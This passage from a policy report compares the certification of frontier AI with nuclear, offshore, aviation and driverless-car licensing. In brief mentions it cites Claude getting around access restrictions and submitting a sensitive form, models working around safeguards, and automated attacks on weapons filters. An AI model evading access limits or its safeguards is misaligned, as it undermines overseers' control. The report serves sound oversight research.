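The same thing happened with the August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released new models in September. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and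 Barnes, 2026) was "relatively lightweight", but still didn't appear until 20 October. A 90-day certificate for the July models would have expired before either review appeared.

Shorter deadlines don't solve this. Anthropic's policy once required evaluations every three months. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round three days late and then extended the interval to six months, because the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. But longer intervals leave the reports out of date. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz remarks that a one-month gap between the coverage date and publication would have seemed fine a year earlier, but now seems like "quite a while". Anthropic fills some of the gap with shorter reports. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), for example, describes cases in which Claude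 got around access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Such reports provide new information quickly, but they don't require anyone to review a safety case.

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, by Xiaofei Zhao, proposes automating the checks on evidence. Each test result is stored as a record that software can read, tied to a digital fingerprint of the exact component it describes. The records form a graph of which claims depend on which results. When a component changes, the software rechecks everything that depends on it and keeps the rest. If a result breaks a rule, the software blocks the release. In the paper's worked example, a chatbot answers questions from a collection of documents. When its live error rate rises from 2% to 5%, past a limit of 4%, the software restores the previous version.

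But automated checks cover only what someone thought to measure and connect. In the same example, 8,000 documents that are 95% accurate join 2,000 that are 80% accurate, and the software calculates an accuracy of 92% for the combined collection. If half of users' questions concern the new documents, though, the answers will draw on material that is only 87.5% accurate on average. Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for evidence that is certain and easy to quantify, and would add signed expert reviews for the rest, which bring back some of the delay.

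Automated attacks on safeguards may be more useful, because they can find failures that nobody listed. Anthropic set a goal of building a system that finds ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October 2026, after comparing the system with several months of bounties. A developer could run such a system on every new version of a filter, but would still need some human attackers, because a filter tuned against one automated attacker may become good at stopping only that attacker.

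Another reply is to build the argument in modules, so that a change to one part doesn't invalidate the others. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with subclaims. One subclaim relies on experience with earlier models, and a reviewer could check it for a new model without reassessing, say, the company's monitoring. But the report also lists as a limitation that capabilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow. If they do, experience with earlier models may be misleading, and a new model may affect most of the other claims at once.

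Dividing a safety case into modules also makes it easy to overlook interactions between them, such as the customers' scripts that gave the coding agent another way into production. Someone has to review these connections after every significant change. The modules about permissions and barriers are the most likely to remain valid when the model changes, so a developer who wants quick reviews has to rely on restrictions that make the product less powerful. The coding agent's customers, for example, have to put its work into production themselves.

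The remaining response is to release models more slowly. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures can keep up. According to Axios, OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities.

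A company that waits alone may lose customers to one that doesn't. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that developers need to slow down, though he considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable. He wants legislation to govern the pace of frontier AI, which would spread the burden across competitors.

Slower public release also doesn't affect how a company uses its own models internally. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff were heavily using the unreleased model to write software and automate engineering. A certificate that covered only public products would miss this use, even though the newest models are used internally before they are released.

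Slower release would also hurt customers. Suppose the coding agent's developer has a new model version ready every two months, a full review takes three months, and the reviewer handles one version at a time. If the reviewer always takes the newest version, customers will miss every third version and get the others, with any security improvements they contain, three or four months late.

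## How nuclear, offshore and aviation regulators limit and renew permission to operate

Reactors, oil platforms and airliners stay in service for decades, so their regulators rarely face a product that changes faster than they can review it. These regulators also rely less on expiry dates than one might expect. Limits in a US reactor's licence can require its operators to shut it down within an hour. The operator of a British oil platform must review its safety case at least every five years. The approval of an aircraft design has no end date.

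### Deadlines in American reactor licences

Every US reactor's licence includes technical specifications, a set of limits that keep the plant within the conditions covered by its safety analysis. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has to approve them. The NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training document, explains that if the analysis uses a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, the specifications set the limit at 1,325.

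Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Technical specifications*, the strictest limits are safety limits, which protect the physical barriers that hold in radioactive material. If a reactor exceeds one, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it without the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's authorisation. Automatic systems must act before the reactor exceeds a safety limit. Limiting conditions for operation set the minimum equipment performance needed for safe operation, such as the number of working pumps. Surveillance requirements specify the tests and inspections that check whether the reactor meets these limits and conditions.

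When equipment fails, the operator usually has a fixed time to repair it. The table gives examples from NRC's *Completion Times* and related parts of the standard specifications for Westinghouse reactors. In hot standby, the chain reaction has stopped but the plant is still hot.

| Event | What the operator must do |
|---|---|
| One pump fails | Repair it within 7 days, or else reach hot standby within 6 more hours and cold shutdown within 36 |
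| A second pump fails before the first is working | Start shutting down within 1 hour, reach hot standby within 7 and cold shutdown within 37 |
| The reactor core exceeds a safety limit | Get back within the limit and reach hot standby within 1 hour |
| Staff discover that they missed a scheduled test | Do the test within 24 hours or one normal test interval, whichever is longer, if they reasonably expect the equipment to pass |

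The seven days make sense only because the plant has another pump. The plant would have less protection if an accident happened during that week, but an accident in any given week is very unlikely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5* applies the same principle to emergency generators. A reactor might be allowed to run indefinitely with two working generators and for seven days with one, but have to shut down within 12 hours with none.

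The coding agent's certificate has no such allowance, because the agent stops taking new tasks as soon as any safeguard fails. If the developer installed a second, independent misuse filter, the reviewer could reasonably allow a day to repair the first.

The NRC points out that a plant could meet every repair deadline and still run indefinitely without ever meeting all its conditions, if different pieces of equipment failed in turn and each was back in service before its own deadline. The specifications therefore require a limit on the total time a plant can run this way. A software company could do the same if its filter was down one week and its activity log the next, so its certificate should also limit the total time.

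A missed test counts as a failed test once the grace period ends. Without this rule, an operator who suspected that a valve was stuck could keep operating by not testing it.

Changing a technical specification means amending the licence, which is slow and expensive. According to the NRC, many operators have therefore moved minor items into a separate manual that they can revise under their own controls. The licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for up to 20 years at a time.

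### British operating rules and ten-yearly reviews

A British nuclear site licence has no expiry date. ONR's *Licence Condition 23*, a guide for inspectors, sets out the duty that takes the place of technical specifications. The operator must write a safety case for anything that may affect safety and identify in it the necessary limits, known as operating rules. The operator must keep to these rules at all times. ONR can approve the most important ones, and the operator then can't change them without ONR's agreement.

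ONR wants staff to be able to measure whether a rule is being followed. The risk of an accidental chain reaction in a sealed glovebox depends on factors such as the mass, enrichment and arrangement of the material, but a good rule just limits the number of containers of a certain type in that glovebox. A scan can check the coding agent's ban on production passwords in scripts, so the ban meets this standard, but a requirement for "adequate human oversight" does not.

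ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* (2016) found that the operator of Britain's power reactors had to seek approval for any change to an approved rule, however little it mattered for safety, and that this created unnecessary work for both the operator and the regulator. American operators had moved minor items out of their licences for a similar reason. An AI regulator will probably face this problem sooner, because software changes every week.

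ONR's *LC 15* describes periodic reviews at three levels: short ones, for example each year or at a planned shutdown, a full one about every ten years, and exceptional ones after an incident. In the full review, the operator checks whether the old safety case is still true, compares the plant with current standards for a new one, and makes any reasonably practicable improvements. If the coding agent's certificate were renewed this way, the agent could pass all its original tests and the developer could still have to install a better filter because competitors now had one.

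### A reactor with cracked bricks

The last years of Hunterston B, a nuclear power station in Scotland, illustrate provisional permission. Each of its two reactors had a core of about 3,000 graphite bricks, with channels for the control rods that shut the reactor down. Radiation gradually cracks the bricks. If enough of them cracked, a severe earthquake might distort the channels and prevent the rods from entering.

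The safety case in force in 2018 had shown that the core could tolerate 700 cracked bricks, but set an operating limit of 350. That March, an inspection of Hunterston B's Reactor 3 found more than 350, and the reactor stayed shut for over two years. ONR said there was still a significant margin, as BBC News' *Over 350 cracks found in Hunterston B nuclear reactor* reported. The lower limit served its purpose by stopping the reactor while there was still time to assess the cracking.

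ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7766 Stage Submission 1* (2020) let Reactor 3 run for about six more months, after which the operator, EDF, would need more inspections and a new safety case. The permission capped the total energy the reactor could produce over its life, because the cracking depends on radiation exposure rather than elapsed time. Similarly, a limit on the coding agent's requests or customer setups tracks its risk more closely than a limit in days. ONR's *Agreement to NP/SC 7799* (2021) allowed about another six months if inspections before the restart were satisfactory. EDF had already announced that it would then close the station.

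Meanwhile, EDF raised the number of cracked bricks it said the core could tolerate from 700 to 1,331 and then to 1,900. It also dropped the separate operating limit, which ONR describes as an arbitrary cap on the core's condition between inspections. For the final period, EDF forecast with 99.9% confidence that Reactor 3 would have no more than 947 cracked bricks after six months, or 1,024 on less favourable assumptions. Both figures were about half the latest tolerance but well above the 700 in the 2018 safety case.

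The limit rose each time the reactor reached it, which a sceptic could call practical drift. EDF attributed the increases to better models of how a cracked core behaves. The main difference from drift is that the reactor stood idle while ONR's specialists in graphite, earthquakes and civil engineering examined the new argument. The delay cost EDF money, so it had a strong incentive to answer their questions. But EDF gave up a simple warning threshold when it dropped the operating limit, and an AI regulator should be wary of a developer who wants to do the same.

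### Piper Alpha and offshore safety cases

On 6 July 1988, workers on Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, started a pump without knowing that a maintenance crew had removed its safety valve. Gas escaped and exploded. Neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire, and 167 people died.

Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, held a 13-month inquiry and made 106 recommendations (Vielvoye, 1990). He later said in a speech that the operator had never systematically identified the platform's hazards (The Press and Journal, *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*). The operator had relied on emergency shutdown valves and a water deluge system, and the first explosion wrecked both. A safeguard is worth very little if the accident can disable it, and an activity log that the coding agent could edit would have the same weakness.

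Until then, a single government department had overseen both oil production and safety, which some people saw as a conflict of interest, according to Energy Voice. Cullen had responsibility for safety transferred to HSE. The new regulations took effect in May 1993, with a transition period, according to HSE's evaluation. Operators finished putting the system in place in November 1995 (Baily, 1996, *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*).

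The operator of a platform has to send HSE a safety case and can't start operating until HSE accepts it. The safety case describes the installation, its major hazards and the measures that control them. Independent specialists check the equipment that safety depends on. HSE's inspectors check that the operator follows the safety case, and they can order dangerous work to stop. The operator also needs HSE's acceptance before making any material change to the safety case.

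The original regulations required operators to resubmit the safety case every three years. Since April 2006, operators have instead had to review it thoroughly at least every five years, or sooner if HSE tells them to. HSE's acceptance doesn't lapse after five years, so in this respect the offshore scheme is weaker than the coding agent's certificate, which requires the developer to make its case again or stop.

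### Aircraft certificates

Aviation regulators issue several separate approvals. A type certificate covers an aircraft's design, a production certificate covers the factory, and an airworthiness certificate covers each individual aircraft. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar system for frontier AI, describes how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues type certificates. The FAA and the manufacturer agree on a list of requirements and on how the manufacturer will show that the design meets each one. Aviation's requirements grew out of decades of accidents. An AI regulator would first have to write such a list, and *Certified Safe* counts this among the main obstacles.

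A failure that would crash an airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer can run enough tests to demonstrate that before the first passenger flight. As Bishop and colleagues explain, aviation guidance instead lets manufacturers of complex systems rely on the thoroughness of their design and checking. This approach implies that testing alone isn't enough, which supports the complaint that AI developers put too much weight on tests of the finished model.

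A type certificate stays valid until the manufacturer surrenders it or the regulator suspends or revokes it. Airlines must maintain their aircraft, and both airlines and manufacturers must report serious faults. If a fault could affect other aircraft of the same type, the regulator issues an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or ground them. Europe also requires a review of each aircraft's condition and records, usually every year.

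*Certified Safe* reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. That accident raised the total more than thirtyfold. Flying is still very safe, but any short record of rare disasters calls for caution.

### Longer flights on two engines

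In 1953 American regulators barred twin-engine airliners from flying more than 60 minutes from an airport where they could land, measured at the plane's speed on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and a plane that had lost one engine needed to land before it lost the other. Jet engines proved far more reliable, and the FAA raised the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and to 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft and airlines that met extra conditions.

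The conditions included a limit on how often engines shut down in flight. The target was about 0.05 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours for 120 minutes and 0.02 for 180. Suppose a flight lasts ten hours and the engines fail independently. The chance that one engine fails and the other then fails during the longest permitted diversion is roughly

2 × 10 × 0.00005 × (2 × 0.00005) = 1 in 10 million

under the first standard, and

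2 × 10 × 0.00002 × (3 × 0.00002) ≈ 1 in 42 million

under the second. The longer permission came with a lower risk, because the engines had to be so much better.

Airlines needed approval as well. An airline that wanted 180 minutes normally had to operate at 120 minutes for about a year first, and had to keep tracking its engine shutdowns afterwards. This is the closest precedent for confidence bootstrapping. The scheme worked well partly because the shutdown of a single engine is a near miss that rarely hurts anyone and is frequent enough to track. For the coding agent, blocked attempts to reach production might be near misses that can be tracked in the same way.

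Regulators haven't always required a service record first. They approved the Boeing 777 to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport before its first passenger flight in 1995, based on its design and an extensive test programme. Boeing could draw on years of experience with earlier twin-engine aircraft, and the physics of jet engines hadn't changed. An AI developer has a much weaker basis for skipping the early steps, because nobody can say with the same confidence how a new model will differ from the last.

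The calculation's weakest assumption is that failures are independent. In 1983 mechanics left small rubber seals out of all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet. All three lost their oil, and the crew barely got back to Miami. Rules for extended flights therefore restrict airlines from having the same mechanic do the same job on both engines of a twin-engine jet in one maintenance visit. The problem is worse in AI because every copy of a model has the same faults, so a second copy that checks the first may miss the first one's errors.

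### Machine learning in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in working out how to approve machine learning. *Innovative approaches to approval and certification* (Contissa, Galli and colleagues, 2024) describes EASA's scale of AI systems. At level 1, the AI assists a person who makes the decisions. At level 2, it works with a person, for instance by proposing solutions that the person evaluates and refines. At level 3A, it acts on its own with a person available to supervise, and at level 3B it acts without any supervision.

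EASA's 2024 guidance covers levels 1 and 2, and only models that stop learning before approval. In it, EASA asks developers to define the operational design domain, show that their data represent it and keep evidence from each stage of training. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first formal regulatory proposal on AI. The coding agent would be close to level 2, since a person approves each merge. With access to production, it could reach level 3, which the 2024 guidance doesn't cover.

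### Nimrod: a safety case that assumed its conclusion

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked or overflowed onto a very hot air duct. The aircraft had an approved safety case, which BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up between 2001 and 2005 with the technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

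Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who investigated for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009). The safety case missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people who worked on it believed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to document what they already believed.

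When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company hadn't told its customer how much was unfinished. The ministry's team then closed outstanding hazards without an adequate basis, and QinetiQ supported the work without properly checking it. Each of the three organisations seems to have trusted that another had done the difficult work.

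Thirty years of flying was also weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because much of the clean record predated changes to the design. The original aircraft had a hot duct near fuel tanks. Engineers extended the hot ducting in 1979 and made mid-air refuelling a permanent feature in 1989, which added another way for fuel to reach it. In 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, and although the crew landed safely, nobody reopened the safety case in response to the near miss.

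Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them short and readable, with the people who operate the equipment helping to write them. He proposed renaming them "risk cases" to keep attention on danger. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. A reviewer of the coding agent could test for this by asking what the company changed as a result of writing the safety case. If it changed nothing, it probably wrote the document after making the decision.

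### The 737 MAX: a wrong assumption about pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017, after the FAA approved it as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. The new model had larger engines mounted farther forward, which altered how it handled in some steep manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail.

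Early in development, MCAS could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to lower speeds and raised the maximum to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor for the wing's angle to the airflow, and it could act repeatedly as long as that reading stayed high.

In its safety assessment, Boeing accepted this design because it assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted movement of the tail and correct it within about four seconds, so a false activation would be serious but manageable. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the movement alone. Boeing hadn't simulated a failed sensor, which also sets off a shaking control column and several misleading warnings. A committee of the US House of Representatives later reported that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds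 to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

Few pilots knew that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked the FAA to leave it out of the manual and the training. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, the company admitted that two of its pilots had given misleading information about the expanded system to the FAA staff responsible for training requirements.

In October 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the aircraft crashed into the sea with 189 people on board. The aircraft had the same fault the day before, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew regain control, and the airline then put it back into service.

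After the crash, the FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the tail's electric motor. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime of several decades. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. Three months later, an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed and killed 157 people. Regulators around the world then grounded the MAX, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares two sensors and acts only once each time they show a high angle. Pilots must also train in a simulator for a failure.

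The change got through an assessment that treated people as a safeguard and assumed a reaction time that nobody had measured under realistic conditions. This is the most useful detail for AI certificates, because the claim that people read the coding agent's merges is the same kind of assumption. The developer could test that assumption before release by planting harmless faults in long merges and counting how many the approvers catch.

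The change happened in steps, and the staff who approved the training hadn't learned of the later ones. A reviewer needs to see the total difference from the originally approved system. The FAA's decision to let the MAX fly after the first crash shows the danger of letting operation continue by default when the evidence threatens the main claim.

### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

The evidence is weak. It consists mostly of expert opinion, plausible reasoning and accident records with many possible explanations.

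Offshore oil ought to be the best test, because Britain introduced safety cases there on a known date. No accident on the scale of Piper Alpha has happened in British waters since. But there had been only one in the 21 years between the first gas production and 1988. If such disasters came at random once every 21 years on average, the chance of none in the 31 years since the system was fully in place would be

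*e*^(−31/21) ≈ 23%,

even if safety cases had no effect whatever. Besides, Britain changed the regulator and many other rules at the same time, and production has since declined. *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, an early academic assessment, called the regulations a major step in the right direction but found gaps. It also noted that a few disasters dominate the North Sea's fatality statistics. Gas leaks would be a better measure, since they are frequent enough to count, though a fall in leaks could reflect falling production as well.

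The best-known criticism of safety cases is Nancy Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, observed that most papers on safety cases explain how to write one or give the author's opinion, and hardly any measure whether safety cases work. Her deeper objection is that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Engineers asked to argue that a system is safe will find reasons to think so, which closely matches what happened with Nimrod. She would have them look for ways the system could be dangerous instead.

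Leveson also pointed to industries that do well without British-style safety cases. The US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires documentary proof of the condition of everything that keeps water out and lets the submarine surface. The Navy has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the six decades since. That drop is too large to be luck, although submarines improved in other ways too. This is better evidence than anything available for safety cases, but SUBSAFE addresses a narrow, well-understood hazard, and no one could yet write an equivalent list of what to check for a frontier model.

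For a 2017 NASA report, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill surveyed more than 50 sources and interviewed nearly a dozen practitioners. They organised the evidence for and against seven claimed benefits of assurance cases, a broader term that includes safety cases. Such a survey can show how the method might help, but it can't measure accident rates. Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, examined methods for calculating confidence in assurance arguments. They found that proponents usually offered an example where the method gave a plausible answer, but that the methods could give implausible answers for other examples. The same doubt applies to numbers like the 86% confidence in the coding agent's three claims.

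Supporters of safety cases can fairly reply to Leveson that the Nimrod safety case was done badly, and that reviewers can counter bias by searching for defeaters and rewarding people who find them. Detailed rules can also let an untested assumption through, as they did with the 737 MAX, which had no British-style safety case. But the defence of safety cases still depends on companies doing the work well under commercial pressure, which Leveson doubts. Feakins and colleagues report a related worry about AI from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

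Britain's experience doesn't show that requiring safety cases will make AI safer. A better reason to require them is that the alternatives are worse for a technology without settled rules. A written argument at least gives outsiders something specific to challenge, provided someone outside the company reads it. Barrell, then head of HSE's offshore division, remarked in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that it often takes a major accident to draw attention to gaps in regulation. To do better, AI regulators could record near misses and design changes from the start, so that in ten years somebody can check whether safety cases made a difference.

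### What carries over to AI

An AI reviewer can copy the older industries' practices of taking limits from the safety argument, setting deadlines for dealing with broken safeguards and extending permission in steps. The conditions that made these practices work are harder to copy. The table compares five conditions that nuclear, offshore and aviation regulators can largely take for granted.

| Condition | In the older industries | In AI | What carries over |
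|---|---|---|---|
| Known physics | Engineers can calculate how a cracked core or a failed engine will behave, and check the result by inspection | No theory predicts what a new model will do with an unfamiliar request | Calculated margins don't, except for ordinary software barriers such as permissions, which engineers can analyse |
| Component failure data | Thousands of similar pumps and engines supply failure rates | Data on one model may not apply to the next, and all copies share the same faults | Counting near misses does, within one version and one kind of work |
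| Slow change | Designs last for decades, so a review every five or ten years is useful | New versions arrive within months | Reviews triggered by changes do; long fixed intervals don't |
| A regulator able to stop operation | ONR can keep a reactor shut, and the FAA can ground a fleet | A developer can switch off a hosted model quickly, but often no outsider can order it to, and nobody can recall published weights | The power to stop does for hosted models, if a law or contract provides it |
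| No adversary in the loop | Safety engineers mostly study faults and mistakes, and security specialists deal with attackers separately | Users attack safeguards every day, and a model may itself work around them | Failure rates from ordinary use don't; the safety case has to cover attacks as well |

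## Automated vehicles and medical AI, already licensed within limits

Driverless taxis and software that reads medical images use machine learning, so their regulators also have to license systems that change often and can behave unpredictably. They approve these systems for narrow tasks. California lets a company's cars drive themselves in named places and conditions, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears software for a stated medical purpose.

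### What a California permit covers

A company that wants to offer driverless cars to the public in California needs a deployment permit from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). A taxi service also needs a permit from the California Public Utilities Commission. The DMV ties each deployment permit to an operational design domain. The table shows three permits from the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025).

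| Company | Area | Hours | Weather | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in and between certain regions | Daytime | No heavy fog, smoke or dust, no snowstorms or flooded highways | 40 mph |
| Nuro | Two counties south of San Francisco | All | Light rain, light to moderate fog | 25–35 mph |
| Waymo | Much of the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles | All | All | All |

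California's DMV tightened its rules in April 2026. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to describe its safety case and the evidence behind it, covering faults, hazards that arise when nothing is broken, the AI itself, cybersecurity and daily operations. The applicant must also certify that its cars are designed so that they can't drive themselves outside the stated conditions, and explain what a car does if it ends up outside them anyway.

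Before applying, the company has to test its cars for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Heavy trucks need ten times as many miles. By the 3/*p* rule, 50,000 miles without a crash shows only that the crash rate is below 60 per million miles. That limit is about 15 times the human rate of 4.06 crashes per million miles, which comes from a study covered by TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The mileage requirement can therefore screen out plainly dangerous cars, but the rest of the safety case has to provide the evidence that a car is any safer than that.

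### Widening a permit and reporting on it

A company must apply for an amended permit before it makes any of seven changes:

- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog
- a new vehicle model
- different days or hours

The application needs an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, another 25,000 test miles. Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026), a law firm's analysis, advises companies to allow time for this when they plan changes.

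The list doesn't include new versions of the driving software or larger fleets. Leaving out software updates lets a company repair faults quickly, but it also means the company itself decides whether each update is as safe as the last. The hypothetical coding agent's certificate is stricter on both points because it fixes the model version and the number of users.

The permit stays valid until the DMV suspends or revokes it or the company gives it up, so the DMV depends on reports to learn when something has changed. Companies report collisions by federal deadlines. Every quarter they report miles driven, vehicles that got stuck and, for some systems, failures that required a person to take over. They must file a report even if nothing happened, so that a missing report can't be mistaken for a lack of incidents. The DMV can use the mileage to calculate incident rates per mile.

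Some of the information comes from outside the company. Since July 2026, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can issue a notice, which the company must send to the DMV within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it urgent. Emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave. The permitted region can therefore shrink almost immediately without anyone reopening the safety case.

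If a problem doesn't justify suspension, the DMV can reduce a company's fleet size, operating area or hours, or require a person in each car. It normally gives 30 days' notice, but it can act at once if there is an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information.

### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

In 2023, Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, became a test of regulators' power to suspend a permit. That April it reported 54% fewer collisions than human drivers over its first million driverless miles. In August the utilities commission let it charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later one of its cars collided with a fire engine, and Cruise agreed to the DMV's request to halve its fleet during its investigation.

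On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car drove about 20 feet towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

Pulling over was a fallback mode, and it would have been sensible after most collisions. Cruise's million miles of driving provided very little evidence about how it would work with a person under the car.

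Cruise staff met officials the next day and played a video of the crash. A law firm that Cruise hired later found that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing the dragging clearly. Staff who knew about the dragging didn't mention it. Cruise also left it out of its first written reports to the federal road safety regulator. The DMV said it learned of the second movement from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

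On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing. It judged the cars unsafe for public use and said that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The utilities commission also suspended the permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise could still test with safety drivers. Two days later it stopped driverless operation across the country. In November it recalled the software in 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned. In December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 Cruise agreed to a $1.5 million federal penalty and, in a separate criminal case, admitted filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024.

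The suspension worked, but it came 22 days after the crash, and for most of that time other Cruise cars were driving with the same flaw. The DMV could act quickly only once it had the facts, and Cruise held them. The 2026 rules require a car to record sensor data for at least 30 seconds before a collision, but in the Cruise case the crucial evidence came after the first impact. The DMV can ask for more footage, but only if it has reason to think there is more to see. A reviewer of the coding agent would do better to receive the full log of every serious incident automatically, including what the agent did after the first error.

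Cruise's lack of candour hurt its permit more than the software fault, which it could repair in weeks. A company that understands this has a strong reason to disclose everything, but only if it expects the regulator to discover what it withholds.

### Waymo's expansion and its safety record

California has instead expanded the area where Waymo, a sister company of Google, can operate. Before November 2025, that area was mainly the San Francisco Peninsula, San Jose and Los Angeles. It now covers the whole Bay Area, Sacramento and nearly all of Southern California down to the Mexican border, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo gave no timetable for using the new area. A permit sets the outer limit, and a careful company can expand within it in smaller steps. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard,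 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026.

Waymo's latest safety figures cover 271 million driverless miles. The company calculates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over that distance, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 1,026 for human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious crashes (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

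Under its published method, Waymo counts every injury crash involving its cars, whoever was at fault. It estimates the human rate from police crash records and traffic data for the areas where it drives. Many minor crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo adjusts the human rate upwards. This is reasonable, but if police records miss, for example, a third of injury crashes, the expected number without the adjustment would be 684 instead of 1,026, and Waymo's reduction would be 73% instead of 82%.

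Hubbard found that nearly half of Waymo's recent miles in California carried no passenger. A human-driven car always has at least one occupant who could get hurt, so the injury figures probably favour Waymo for a reason unrelated to how well it drives. Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, also advises caution about the method.

Outside researchers reached a similar conclusion with a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%. That study covered about 50 million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's total. It seems that Waymo's cars crash much less often than the average human driver in the places where they operate, and that the exact percentage depends on the method.

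However, an average can hide a local problem. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the institute's result. Austin's school district had also complained in late 2025 that Waymo cars kept illegally passing its stopped school buses, even after an update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then recalled the software. This behaviour is unacceptable even when no child is hit, but a count of crashes would not include it.

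Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, though the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. The rate is the better measure of how well the cars drive, but residents experience the total number of crashes, which a regulator can limit by capping the size of the fleet.

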